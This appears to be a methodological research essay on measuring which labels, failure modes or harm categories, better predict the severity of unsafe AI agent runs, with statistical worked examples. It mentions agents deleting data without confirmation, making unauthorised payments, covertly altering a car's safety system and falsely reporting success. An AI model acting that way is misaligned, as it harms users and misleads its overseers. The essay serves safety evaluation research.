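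Model votes don't necessarily solve this. For an earlier version of *ATBench* with 500 trajectories and the same label lists, *AgentDoG* describes having four models vote on the verdict and on each label, with people resolving ties. People also reviewed every trajectory on which the models disagreed about safety, but only a fifth of the rest, which counted as easy. A trajectory that all four models labelled unsafe was therefore in the easy group even if they disagreed about how the agent had failed.

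The vote seems to have settled fewer failure modes than this description implies. In the same paper's tests, three of the four voters, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ, matched the final failure mode in only 20.4%, 17.6% and 14.4% of cases. Any label with at least two of the four votes must have had one from these three models. Their scores add up to about 52%, so the vote decided at most about half of the failure-mode labels, unless the models answered differently when voting than when tested. The other labels probably came from human reviewers or from the generator's original plan.

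### What labelling errors do to the comparison

Suppose there are only two failure modes, equally common, and that 60% of runs with the first and 20% of runs with the second cause severe harm. The true gap is 40 points. Annotators choose the right label with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated to severity. A share p of the runs given the first label belongs there, so the proportion of severe runs under that label is 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p). Under the second label it is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p). The evaluator therefore sees a gap of 0.4(2p − 1).

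If annotators assign failure labels correctly 67.3% of the time, the measured proportions of severe runs in the two failure categories are 47% and 33%, a gap of about 14 points. If two harm categories have the same true proportions but annotators label them correctly 84.7% of the time, the measured proportions are 54% and 26%, a gap of about 28 points. The harm labels therefore appear twice as good at predicting severity, even though the true categories are equally informative. The distortion is larger still in explained variance, which depends on the square of the gap. Perfect labels would explain about 17% of the variance in whether a run is severe, while these harm labels explain 8% and these failure labels 2%. An evaluator would also need about four times as many runs to detect the smaller gap.

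Labeling mistakes shrink the gap less with fourteen categories than with two, because with two every mistake lands in the opposite category. If k categories are equally common and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the gap between any two categories shrinks to (kp − 1)/(k − 1) of its true size, which for k = 2 is 2p − 1, as before. The table applies this formula to 14 failure modes and 10 harm categories, assuming a true gap of 40 points.

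| Who assigns the labels | Failure modes correct | Gap that remains | Harm categories correct | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 67.3% | 26 points | 84.7% | 33 points |
| Trained model in *AgentDoG 1.5* | 27.5% | 9 points | 62.9% | 24 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 3 points | 30.2% | 9 points |

Failure-mode labels are at a moderate disadvantage when trained people assign both kinds of label, but when models do, the disadvantage is so large that the comparison is hardly worth making. If GPT-5.4 assigns both labels in a study and harm categories predict severity better, the result may show only that GPT-5.4 is better at identifying harms than failure modes.

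Annotators do not confuse all categories equally often, and how much their mistakes weaken the prediction of harm severity depends on which ones they confuse. The mistakes have little effect if they are mostly between categories that are about equally severe. If annotators mostly confuse one mild category with one severe category, the two-category calculation is more accurate for that pair. A team can find out which categories get confused only by having several people label the same runs and comparing their labels.

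An evaluator who knows the error rate can divide the observed gap by the fraction above to estimate the gap that perfect labels would show. This also magnifies the sampling noise, and it requires a good estimate of p. Fifty trajectories spread over 14 failure modes average fewer than four per mode, far too few to estimate separate error rates. Evaluators should use the corrected figure when asking whether the way an agent fails is related to the severity of the harm. A company that will rely on a model's labels to sort its incident queue should use the uncorrected figure, because those labels will contain errors.

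### Labels coloured by hindsight

The labelling mistakes discussed so far are unrelated to severity, and such mistakes usually hide a real difference. An annotator who knows how a run ended can also create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose there are 100 runs with the failure mode "unconfirmed action" and 100 with "flawed planning", and 40 runs in each group are severe. Because unconfirmed action sounds more reckless, annotators mislabel ten severe flawed-planning runs as unconfirmed action and ten mild unconfirmed-action runs as flawed planning. Now 50% of the runs labelled as unconfirmed action are severe, compared with 30% of those labelled as flawed planning. This 20-point gap comes entirely from the mislabelling, even though 90% of the labels are correct, which is better than the students managed on either list.

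Under the *ATBench* rules, knowledge of the harm can influence the failure label. Annotators have to pick the "dominant" failure, the one most central to the causal chain, which is hard to do without knowing what the chain led to. Labelling the failure before the harm does little to prevent this influence if the annotator has already read the whole trajectory. The prompt for models has the same weakness because it has them give the source, the failure mode and the harm in a single answer.

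Reviewers can instead label the first mistake that mattered. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a study of failed web tasks, reviewers looked for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of success. That rule depends less on how the run ended, although a reviewer who knows that the task failed may still see warning signs that weren't obvious at the time.

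The stronger remedy is to blind the failure annotators by cutting the trajectory before the damage appears. In the disk-space run, they would see everything up to and including the delete command, but not whether a snapshot existed or how the researcher reacted. The step labels from Gu and colleagues mark the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. A team could use these labels to end the trajectory right after the violating action, before the tool's reply.

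Blinded annotators can miss failures that become visible only after the agent acts. In the published version of the COVID example, the user asks the agent to enter a positive status "based on confirmed lab results", and the agent does so. The evidence that something is wrong, including a negative laboratory record, comes in the tool's reply to the update, so a blinded annotator might well call the action safe. That may be the fairer judgement of the agent's behaviour, but it would remove the run from the failure count or change its label. Runs in which the agent falsely reports success are also hard to blind, since the annotator has to read the report and know what happened.

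A sensible compromise is to hide the endings of runs when assigning every failure label that can be judged without them, and have a second group label a sample of the same runs with the endings included. If the second group uses certain labels more often than the first for severe runs, hindsight is the likely reason, although some of the differences will reflect evidence that was missing from the cut version.

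### Other ways to improve the labels

Severity needs its own annotators, for the reasons given in the discussion of severity scales. Ideally, a third group would assign the harm categories. This would mean paying three groups to annotate the same trajectories, although the failure group can stop reading at the cut and the severity group needs only a description of what changed.

An option that needs fewer people is to have the same people assign both labels, but in separate passes. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), two judges worked independently from fixed codebooks and labelled the simulated user's behaviour and the agent's failure mode in separate passes. The study excluded cases where they disagreed on the failure mode. This made the labels cleaner, but the 139 remaining pairs of runs can't show how common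 each failure is. Excluding disputed runs would be especially risky in a severity study, because the failure modes that are hardest to label could be unusually severe or unusually mild.

Merging categories that annotators confuse will usually raise agreement. The codebook in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) groups mistakes into broad families, including one with ten categories of memory and context mistakes, so a team could use only the families. *ATBench* already groups its four tool-related failure modes under "improper tool use", so merging them would leave 11 categories. But that would not fix the confusion between the payment and the funding denial, because misleading information belongs to a different family. A pilot study is a better guide to which categories to merge than the taxonomy's headings.

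Merging two failure modes stops annotators from confusing them, but it also loses detail. If a team merges the two failure modes with severe-harm rates of 60% and 20%, every run in the merged category gets the same forecast of 40%. The team should decide which labels to merge before it sees any severity grades. Otherwise it could keep the distinctions that happen to predict severity in its sample and merge the rest, which would make whichever list it adjusted look more predictive than it is.

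Allowing several labels per run describes failures more accurately, since an agent can skip a confirmation and also use the wrong parameter. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), annotators judged each of 18 failure types separately, and a label was included if any annotator marked it as a match in either of two rounds. This rule catches failures that one annotator misses, but it also includes one annotator's mistakes. Multiple labels also complicate the forecast, because adding up the expected severity for each failure mode would count a run with two labels twice. The WebArena-Lite audit used a primary label with a free-text note for secondary effects, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but the notes are hard to analyse.

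Finally, the team should finalize its codebook, the written definitions and rules for choosing between labels, before the main round of labelling. Changes in wording can greatly affect which labels are assigned. In the *Harbor-Index* work, a model using the original definition of an agent timeout reached a kappa of 0.48 for that category. When the researchers added elaborate instructions to give timeouts priority, the model never assigned the label and kappa fell to zero. A team that keeps adjusting definitions while looking at the results could unintentionally change the outcome of the comparison.

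A fixed codebook will miss some new kinds of failure, so it needs an "other" category and a record of what goes there. It also becomes outdated quickly. The training data for *AgentDoG 1.5*, which extends the scheme to the OpenClaw and Codex agent systems, covers 21 failure modes, up from 14, but only 11 harm categories, up from 10. The number of failure modes grows as agents gain new tools, and annotators can confuse each new mode with existing ones.

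### Why *ATBench* cannot settle the question

No agent chose the actions in the 497 unsafe *ATBench* trajectories, which makes it difficult to use them to test which label better predicts severity, even if a severity grade were added to each. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark that does run agents, accurately describes *ATBench* as an offline evaluation of constructed trajectories. *ATBench* was designed to test whether models can diagnose unsafe behaviour, not to measure how often agents misbehave.

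Construction begins with the labels. A planner receives a risk source, a failure mode, a harm category and a set of tools, and drafts a scenario to fit them. Language models then write the user's request, the tool calls, the tools' replies and the agent's responses. For example, if the plan specifies an unconfirmed action that leads to financial harm, the simulated agent acts without confirmation and someone loses money. Automatic filters remove implausible results before the human audit.

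*AgentDoG* gives more detail about sampling in its version of the generator, which draws each of the three labels independently and balances the categories. A failure mode and a harm therefore appear together because the generator paired them and the result passed the filters. A count of 20 trajectories that combine unconfirmed actions with privacy harm does not measure how often real agents cause privacy harm by acting without confirmation. The same caution applies to Agent-SafetyBench, an earlier benchmark whose designers anticipated some of the failure labels for the test cases.

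Independent sampling would help in a real experiment, because it keeps one label from serving as a proxy for the other. But here the size of the damage is also invented as part of the story, so a severity grade would mostly measure what payment, leak or injury a language model generates as plausible for the labels in the plan.

None of the three lists includes a severity grade, and the categories are a poor substitute for one. "Physical and health harm" covers both a wrong entry in a patient's record and a secret change to a car's collision-avoidance system. The wasteful email checks count as functional harm, but at 2.50 each, checking all 500 contacts would cost 1,250. If the ledger is in dollars, that is more than eight times the loss from the misdirected payment, which counts as financial harm.

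## Selecting runs so that stakes and task difficulty do not decide the result

Running real agents avoids the problem of invented damage, but a team's choice of runs can still create or hide a link between failure mode and severity.

### Tasks and tools with different stakes

Suppose a team tests an agent on a production database and on a calendar. Severe harm follows 60% of unsafe database runs and 10% of unsafe calendar runs, whatever the agent did wrong. In the database tests, the agent acts without confirmation 40 times and trusts a false tool result 10 times. In the calendar tests, it acts without confirmation 10 times and trusts a false result 40 times. When the team pools the runs, 50% of the unconfirmed actions lead to severe harm, compared with 20% of the trusted false results, although the failure mode made no difference in either setting. The team can avoid this error by comparing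 failure modes within each kind of task and then averaging the differences, which here gives zero. Pooling can also hide a real difference if the more dangerous failure happens mostly in low-stakes tasks.

Running every task equally often does not balance the sample of unsafe runs, because some tasks produce more of them than others. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), the "helpful" variant of Mistral-Large faced ten scenarios 240 times each. It authorised the harmful act in 55% of runs about consumer data terms and 96% of runs about a drug launch. A pooled sample of unsafe runs would therefore include 132 from the data terms scenario and about 230 from the drug launch.

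If a study assigns severity to the test item, as *CAPSafe* assigns it to the cause of the hazard, a label can predict only the stakes of the task. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), which tests whether models notice that waiting has become dangerous, rates 9 of its items as catastrophic, 14 as high and 1 as medium, so severity varies little even between tasks.

An agent's tools also limit how severe its failures can be. If a team tests unconfirmed actions in a mail program that only saves drafts, and false claims in one that sends messages, unconfirmed actions will look harmless. The team should record the worst effect each environment allows and compare failure modes only across environments where that effect is equally severe.

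An undo function can also change how often an agent fails. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a reservation when two fitted the description, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. It also tested 13 agents with a reversible version of the action. On one type of request, four of these agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when they could undo the action.

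A failure mode can look milder than it is if it occurs more often in low-stakes tasks. Suppose an agent acts without confirmation in 60% of reversible tasks and 30% of irreversible ones, and the team runs equal numbers of each. Two-thirds of its unconfirmed actions will be in reversible tasks, compared with half for a failure that is equally common in both. The team can avoid this bias by averaging severity within each kind of task and then giving the two averages equal weight.

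### A few models that supply most of the failures

All 94 harmful episodes in Owiredu-Ashley's trial came from one older model, GPT-4o mini. Less extreme imbalances are common. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, partly on cases in which the agent could not safely do what the user asked. Frontier models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of these cases, and general open-weight models in 58% to 83%. At the midpoints of these ranges, if both groups contributed the same number of runs, about two-thirds of the unsafe runs would come from open-weight models.

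Pooling runs from different models can mislead if the models differ in both how they fail and how much damage they do. A weak model might often use wrong tool parameters and rarely repair the damage, while a stronger model makes other mistakes and restores what it breaks. Wrong parameters would then look severe in the pooled data, even if they were no worse than other failures within each model. Teams should compare failure modes within each model, give the models equal weight, and collect extra runs from models that seldom fail.

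Even with extra runs, the newest models may not fail often enough for us to measure severity. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, when a search showed one matching record but reported that there were two, 23 of 36 earlier agents acted in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted in that setting, so we can't tell from the earlier agents' failures how severe this mistake would be if the newer models made it.

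### Quotas

Teams often collect the same number of runs for each failure mode so that they don't miss rare modes. If they choose runs at random within each mode, the average severity of each mode remains correct, but equalizing the numbers can greatly change how well the labels seem to predict severity overall.

For example, suppose that 95% of unsafe runs have a failure mode that causes severe harm 20% of the time, and the other 5% have one that causes it 60% of the time. In a natural sample, the failure mode explains about 4% of the variance in whether a run is severe. In a sample with equal numbers of runs from each mode, it explains about 17%, because the rare mode accounts for half of the runs. Quotas on failure modes also change the mix of runs within each harm category, so estimates of each category's average severity can be wrong.

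The remedy is to record how common each mode was before the quota and weight the runs to match. In this example, each run with the common mode would count 1.9 times (95% divided by 50%) and each run with the rare mode 0.1 times. This weighting is impossible for *ATBench*, where even the roughly equal split between safe and unsafe trajectories comes from the design, because Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe versions from the same scenarios.

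### Studying only unsafe runs

Selecting only unsafe runs can create an association that does not exist among all runs. Suppose that an agent skips confirmation in 200 of 1,000 runs, and that severe harm follows 10% of runs whether or not it asked. The team counts a run as unsafe if the agent skipped confirmation or the harm was severe, much as *R-Judge* does in its exception for unconfirmed risky actions. The unsafe set then contains all 200 runs without confirmation, of which 20 were severe, and the 80 severe runs in which the agent asked. Within this set, the rate of severe harm is 10% when the agent skipped confirmation and 100% when it asked, so skipping confirmation appears to protect against severe harm.

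Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when a study selects cases using something that both variables affect, here the judgement that a run was unsafe. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in a simplified version of early testing in Britain. If only health workers and people ill enough for hospital get tests, health workers will seem to have milder illness than everyone else in the data, even if their exposure makes them sicker on average.

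The bias is less of a problem for prediction than for causal claims. Griffith and colleagues point out that a forecast can still work for cases selected in the same way as those it was built on. A team that wants to rank the runs flagged by its monitor can therefore study flagged runs. It should not use the result to decide which failure to fix, or to forecast harm across all of an agent's work.

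A sample of only unsafe runs also leaves out the failures that agents fixed. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. If agents usually correct wrong parameters but rarely reverse unwanted payments, a sample of unsafe runs will make wrong parameters look more dangerous than they usually are.

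Including safe runs would reduce the collider bias that comes from studying only harmful ones, but a safe run's outcome label would have to be "none", which also reveals its severity grade. It is better to split the forecast in two. The team can use all runs to test whether the failure mode predicts any harm, then use only the harmful runs to compare how well the two labels predict severity. The second comparison is still open to collider bias, so the team should treat it as a forecast for harmful runs rather than an estimate of what causes severity.

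### Guardrails that block some failures

A guardrail can make a dangerous failure mode look mild by stopping its worst cases. If an agent tries to delete files in both shared and personal folders, and the guardrail blocks only the shared deletions, the completed deletions will affect only the user. Grading attempts separately from completed effects shows that the agent also tried to delete other people's files.

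Some guards also make different decisions about the same action. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran the same cases repeatedly through the classifier that reviews its agents' actions, looking for cases it might allow six times and block four. If a guard treated identical unauthorised payments that way, no label of the agent's behaviour could predict which ones would go through. The team can replay each blocked or completed action through the guard several times and record how often the guard blocks it.

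Turning the guard off in the sandbox is simpler, but it may change the agent's behaviour. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe responses became unsafe. In some of these cases, the agents may have behaved differently. But the judges assessed safety in context, so in other cases they may have rated the same action unsafe because nobody could now stop it.

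### How a predictor can recognise hard tasks instead of failing runs

The best evidence of how much the choice of runs can matter comes from research on ordinary task failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) examines systems that watch an agent at work and predict whether it will fail. Published AUROC scores for these systems are often between 0.85 and 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

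One example in the study uses two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other only once. A predictor that uses no information from the individual runs can assign a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.90 across all 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task, because every attempt at the same task has the same score.

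To measure this at scale, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used collections in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly:

- SWE-agent has 80,036 runs of three Llama 3 models on 3,591 coding tasks.
- SWE-rebench has 67,074 runs of one Qwen model on 6,306 coding tasks.
- LiveClawBench has 6,834 runs of 17 models on 134 tasks in ten domains.
- Latent Programming Horizons has 10,000 runs, with two models attempting each of 500 coding tasks ten times.

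They then split the usual pooled score into two parts:

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(across)

Here A(within) compares failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, A(across) compares all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that have the same task and model. In these collections w was less than 0.07%, so more than 99.9% of the pooled score came from comparing runs that differed in task, model or both.

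| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for the same task and model, without reading the run | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Task description and code repository | SWE-agent | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns of the run | SWE-rebench | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
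| EarlyEval, a released monitor, before the agent acts | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

On LiveClawBench, a predictor given only the same model's results on its other attempts at the task scored 0.894. Adding the full current run raised this to 0.923. Differences between tasks mattered far more than differences between models: a predictor given only task information scored 0.826, while one given only the model's identity scored 0.568. Among runs of the same task, probes of the models' internal activity did little better than chance, averaging 0.509 and 0.513 for the two models tested.

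In simulations that replayed recorded runs under a token budget, stopping runs early helped solve more tasks only if the monitor's within-task score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to attempt helped much more. With a budget of two million tokens, one policy that did this solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when tasks were attempted in turn.

The study does not rule out warning signs in runs. Within-task scores rose as runs went on, and the failures of weaker models were easier to predict. On LiveClawBench, the within-task score was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Most of the data came from coding, although four customer-service domains in the tau2-bench benchmark had a similar structure.

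Two related studies make it unlikely that this is a quirk of one dataset. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published method that predicts from the first few tokens whether a model will solve a maths problem. The method scored 0.849 when comparing attempts across problems and 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The original study had only one attempt per problem, so it could not show whether the method detected anything about the attempt itself.

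Holding the task fixed can reverse a finding. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Failed runs were longer overall because hard tasks take longer and fail more often.

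### What this implies for failure-mode labels

The same problem arises when predicting severity instead of task failure. Tasks differ in how dangerous they are, just as they differ in difficulty. A failure label that is common in dangerous tasks will predict severity across tasks even if it can't separate the severe runs of a task from the mild ones. In a study with 200 tasks and five runs of each, only 0.4% of all pairs of runs share a task, so a pooled score would almost entirely measure how well the label identifies dangerous tasks.

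A team can check whether a failure label mainly identifies dangerous tasks by comparing it with a forecast based on the average severity of the same model's other runs of the same task. If the label predicts severity no better than this forecast, and no better than chance within tasks, then it is mainly identifying dangerous tasks. It can still help rank a queue of runs from many tasks, but the team could get the same information by recording what each task puts at risk.

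Outcome labels are even more prone to this problem because the task often determines the kind of harm. When an agent that pays invoices causes harm, for example, the harm will mostly be financial. If every harmful run of a task has the same harm category, the outcome label scores exactly 0.5 within that task, even if it might be informative elsewhere. A fair within-task comparison therefore needs tasks that can lead to more than one kind of harm, such as a payment task in which the agent might also reveal customers' bank details.

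Failure labels could easily do much better within tasks than early monitors, which scored near chance, because annotators have more information. An annotator sees everything the agent did up to the delete command, whereas a monitor at the fifth turn must predict what the agent will do.

### Natural samples and repeated runs

The simplest sound design is to take a random sample of everything a team's agents did over some period. The team records how many runs each model made on each kind of task, with which tools and guards, and how many of those runs were safe. If there are too many safe runs to label, annotators can label one in twenty and count each of those twenty times. This design shows how common each failure is and how severe it usually is. But certain failures tend to occur at certain stakes, and a random sample often has too few exceptions to separate the effect of the failure from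 the effect of the stakes.

Comparing repeated runs of the same task by the same model removes differences in stakes, tools and difficulty. However, many tasks contribute nothing to the comparison because all their runs are equally severe. If each run has a probability q of severe harm, r runs will include both severe and milder results with probability 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For q = 0.1, that is 41% with five runs and 88% with twenty. The share of usable tasks will be lower because the runs must also differ in their failure modes.

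The runs should be as independent as possible. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies runs launched together as a likely source of correlation, because they share infrastructure and may use nearly deterministic settings. Spreading the runs over several days helps. The paper also warns that keeping only tasks with a minimum number of runs can bias the result, so a team should disclose if it drops tasks on which the agent often crashed.

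Even when runs repeat a task perfectly, evaluators don't control how the agent fails. An early misreading of the request might lead the agent both to skip a confirmation and to delete more files, and evaluators would then wrongly attribute the extra deletions to the skipped confirmation. Repeated runs also can't show how a failure would turn out under different stakes, since each task has only one setting.

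### A crossed experiment

An experiment can separate failure from stakes by assigning both. In the disk-space task, the team could write two openings for the agent to continue:

- In the *unconfirmed action* opening, the agent has an accurate list of backups but starts deleting without asking the researcher.
- In the *failure to validate* opening, the agent has asked for and received approval, but it relied on a wrong list of backups that it never checked.

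In both, the agent then chooses which of ten folders to delete and may stop, check or restore them. One folder has no backup at low stakes, and seven have none at high stakes. The stakes therefore affect the chance of permanent loss without deciding the result of every run. A run counts as severe if it leaves damage that nobody can undo.

These four cells contain only data loss, so they cannot test outcome labels. The team also needs two versions of a payment task with the same two failures. The bank can't recall one of the ten possible payments in the first version, and can't recall seven in the second. For this comparison, whether anyone can undo the harm is a better measure than the L0 to L6 scale, which would put any payment to an outsider at L4 and so partly determine in advance how the harm categories compare.

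With 25 versions of each task and four runs of each version per cell, each of the eight cells would have 100 runs, for a total of 800 per model. If the runs were independent, this would usually be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two cells, or 10 points between the two failure modes overall. Every version of a task appears with both failures and both stakes, which makes comparisons between failures and between stakes more precise. The comparison between harm categories is weaker because it depends on 25 versions of one task and 25 of another. The experiment is feasible by current standards, since *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested each of eight models under 64 conditions and collected 84,540 runs in total.

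| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| One failure mode is more severe at both stakes levels and in both tasks | Failure-mode labels |
| One task is more severe than the other, whichever failure mode the agent has | Outcome labels |
| Severity differs only between low and high stakes | Neither label; evaluators should record the effect properties |
| The failure modes differ only at high stakes | Failure-mode labels, if the forecaster also knows the stakes |

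Researchers have already made such controlled changes in existing benchmarks. Shang and colleagues cut each of 157 *R-Judge* records at a decision point and changed one feature at a time, such as how many people an action affects or whether it is reversible. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs in which the proposed action is identical and a single fact determines whether it is safe. Two reviewers checked 120 pairs and both approved 87.5% of them on every criterion. But both benchmarks classify actions only as safe or unsafe and stop at the agent's next action, so neither can be used to determine which label predicts severity.

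*SameFact* also shows why the team should assign the failure instead of waiting for it to happen. When the changed fact concerned the action's effect and the model was free to do something else, Qwen3.8-27B chose the unsafe action 40 percentage points less often than the safe one. GLM-4.7-Flash did not change its choices. If the team relied on natural failures, the high-stakes cells would contain few failures from cautious models and many from careless ones, and the problem of model mix would return.

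Assigned failures may be unrealistic. An agent that would normally have asked may notice that its earlier behaviour was odd and correct it. The result could also depend on how wrong the false backup list is, so the 25 versions should vary this. Because the experiment makes every failure equally common, the team also needs a natural sample to find out how much each one contributes to harm in practice.

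### Unseen environments and models

The most demanding test is to fix the forecasts and apply them to environments and models not used to build them. For example, a team could fit the forecasts on six environments and four models, then test them on two new environments and two newer models. Holding out single runs is not enough, because a label can then predict severity by identifying a task that also appears in the fitting data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoided this for the predictors they trained by keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the split.

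The results also suggest that new models and new environments need separate tests. Two models' success rates on the same 500 tasks correlated at 0.86, so one model's record predicted well which tasks the other would solve. But when the policy used results from SWE-agent to choose tasks in SWE-rebench, it solved 46.1 tasks, compared with 52.5 when it started with no information about the tasks. A severity forecast could similarly work for a new model in a familiar office but fail when that model is used in a hospital.

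## Cross-tabulating the labels and comparing their predictions

When every unsafe run has a failure label, a harm label and a severity grade, the team can count how often each combination occurs. It needs three tables:

- *Failure mode by harm category* shows how much the two labels overlap. If nearly every unauthorised disclosure is also a privacy harm, almost no runs in the sample can reveal which of the two labels carries the information about severity.
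- *Failure mode by severity* shows how the runs with each failure mode are spread over the severity levels.
- *Harm category by severity* does the same for each kind of harm.

Many of the cells will be nearly empty. With the 14 failure modes and 10 harm categories in *ATBench*, the first table has 140 cells, so the 497 unsafe trajectories labelled by Li and colleagues would average about 3.6 per cell. Splitting each cell by five severity levels gives 700 cells, more than there are runs, so a team can't simply look up how severe unconfirmed actions are when they cause financial harm. The two severity tables are fuller, averaging about 7 and 10 runs per cell, but some rows will still have only a few runs because real failures are unevenly distributed. The tables should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see when "50% severe" means one run out of two.

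Small counts also make the usual chi-squared test for association unreliable. *StereoTales* (2026), a framework for finding stereotypes in the open-ended output of language models, had this problem and used a Fisher test with Monte Carlo estimation instead. For severity, this test would shuffle the grades among the runs thousands of times and count how often a shuffled table is at least as extreme as the real one. If several runs share a task, it should shuffle the grades only within tasks, or differences between tasks will look like an association between label and severity.

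### Measuring association with Cramér's V

Cramér's V summarises a whole table as one number between 0 (no association) and 1 (complete association). It starts from the count that each cell would have if label and severity were unrelated, which is E = (row total × column total) / n, where n is the number of runs. If O is the actual count, then χ² is the sum of (O − E)² / E over all cells. For a table with r rows and c columns, MathWorld's *Cramér's V* gives the formula

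V = √( χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

When severity has only two values, severe and not severe, V² is the share of the variance in severity that the label explains.

V ignores the order of the severity levels. A failure mode whose runs are all L2 or L5 could have the same V as one whose runs are all L2 or L3, so the team has to read the table as well as the number.

A longer list of categories also raises V by chance. If annotators assigned labels at random to 200 runs with five severity levels, V would average about 0.25 for 14 failure modes and 0.21 for 10 harm categories. With 497 runs, the averages would be about 0.16 and 0.13. Bergsma (2013), in *A bias correction for Cramér's V and Tschuprow's T*, subtracts the association expected by chance and slightly adjusts the size of the table:

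- φ² = χ²/n − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1), or zero if this is negative
- r′ = r − (r − 1)²/(n − 1), and c′ = c − (c − 1)²/(n − 1)
- corrected V = √( φ² / min(r′ − 1, c′ − 1) )

In Bergsma's simulations, the correction helped most with large tables and small samples, which is the situation here. *StereoTales* also uses the correction and keeps only associations above 0.3/√d, where d is one less than the smaller of the table's row and column counts. For 14 failure modes and five severity levels, that threshold is 0.15. Without the correction, the average association for random labels on 497 runs would exceed it.

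### An example with 200 runs

In this invented example, a team has 200 unsafe runs, with two failure modes (A and B), two harm categories (X and Y) and two kinds of tool. Harm is severe in 75% of runs with irreversible tools and 10% of runs with reversible tools, regardless of the failure mode or harm category. But failure A happens mostly with irreversible tools and failure B mostly with reversible ones. Harm X is also associated with irreversible tools and harm Y with reversible ones, though less strongly.

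| Label | Severe, irreversible tools | Severe, reversible tools | Severe, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 60 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 62 of 100 |
| Failure B | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 23 of 100 |
| Harm X | 45 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 49 of 100 |
| Harm Y | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36 of 100 |

If label and severity were unrelated, each failure mode would have 42.5 severe runs. The actual counts are 62 and 23, which gives χ² = 31.1 and V = √(31.1/200), or about 0.39. For the harm labels, χ² is 3.5 and V is about 0.13. On this comparison alone, failure modes appear to predict severity much better than harm categories.

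However, V is zero for both labels among the runs with irreversible tools and among the runs with reversible tools. The failure label predicted severity better in the pooled table only because it better predicts which tool the agent used. The log already records the tool, and the V between tool and severity is 0.66.

Whether a team should hold the tool constant depends on what it wants to know. A careless agent may be more likely to choose an irreversible tool when a reversible one is available. If so, carelessness causes some of its harm through the choice of tool, and comparing only runs that used the same tool leaves that harm out. This doesn't matter to a reviewer who is ranking flagged runs and can see the tool in the log. But a developer deciding which failure to fix needs to count that harm, and so should hold constant only facts settled before the run began, such as which tools the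 agent had.

### Four forecasts

Real runs differ in many ways besides the tool, and splitting the tables by every difference would soon leave the cells empty. A regression can account for several of these differences at once. Since severity levels are ranks, it should be an *ordinal regression*, which predicts the probability of each level without assuming that the levels are evenly spaced.

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordered ratings assumed equal spacing between the ratings. They cite earlier work showing that this assumption can produce false findings, hide real ones and reverse which group has the higher average.

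The standard ordinal model imagines a continuous severity score behind the grades, with cutpoints where one grade gives way to the next. It predicts

P(Y ≤ k) = F(τₖ − η)

where Y is the grade, τₖ is the cutpoint above level k, and η adds up the effects of everything the forecaster knows about the run. F turns the result into a probability, usually as F(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A larger η means a more severe forecast.

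Suppose the cutpoints between L2, L3, L4 and L5 are −1, 0 and 2. A run with η = 0 has a 27% chance of being L2, 23% L3, 38% L4 and 12% L5. If a failure mode adds 1 to η, the chances become 12%, 15%, 46% and 27%.

The team fits four versions of this model to the same runs. Here X stands for the basic facts about the run, F for the failure mode, H for the harm category and e for the forecast error on held-out tasks.

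| Forecast | What the forecaster knows | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Tool, traits of the task, and which model the agent uses | e(X) |
| Failure | The same facts and the failure mode | e(X, F) |
| Harm | The same facts and the harm category | e(X, H) |
| Both | The same facts and both labels | e(X, F, H) |

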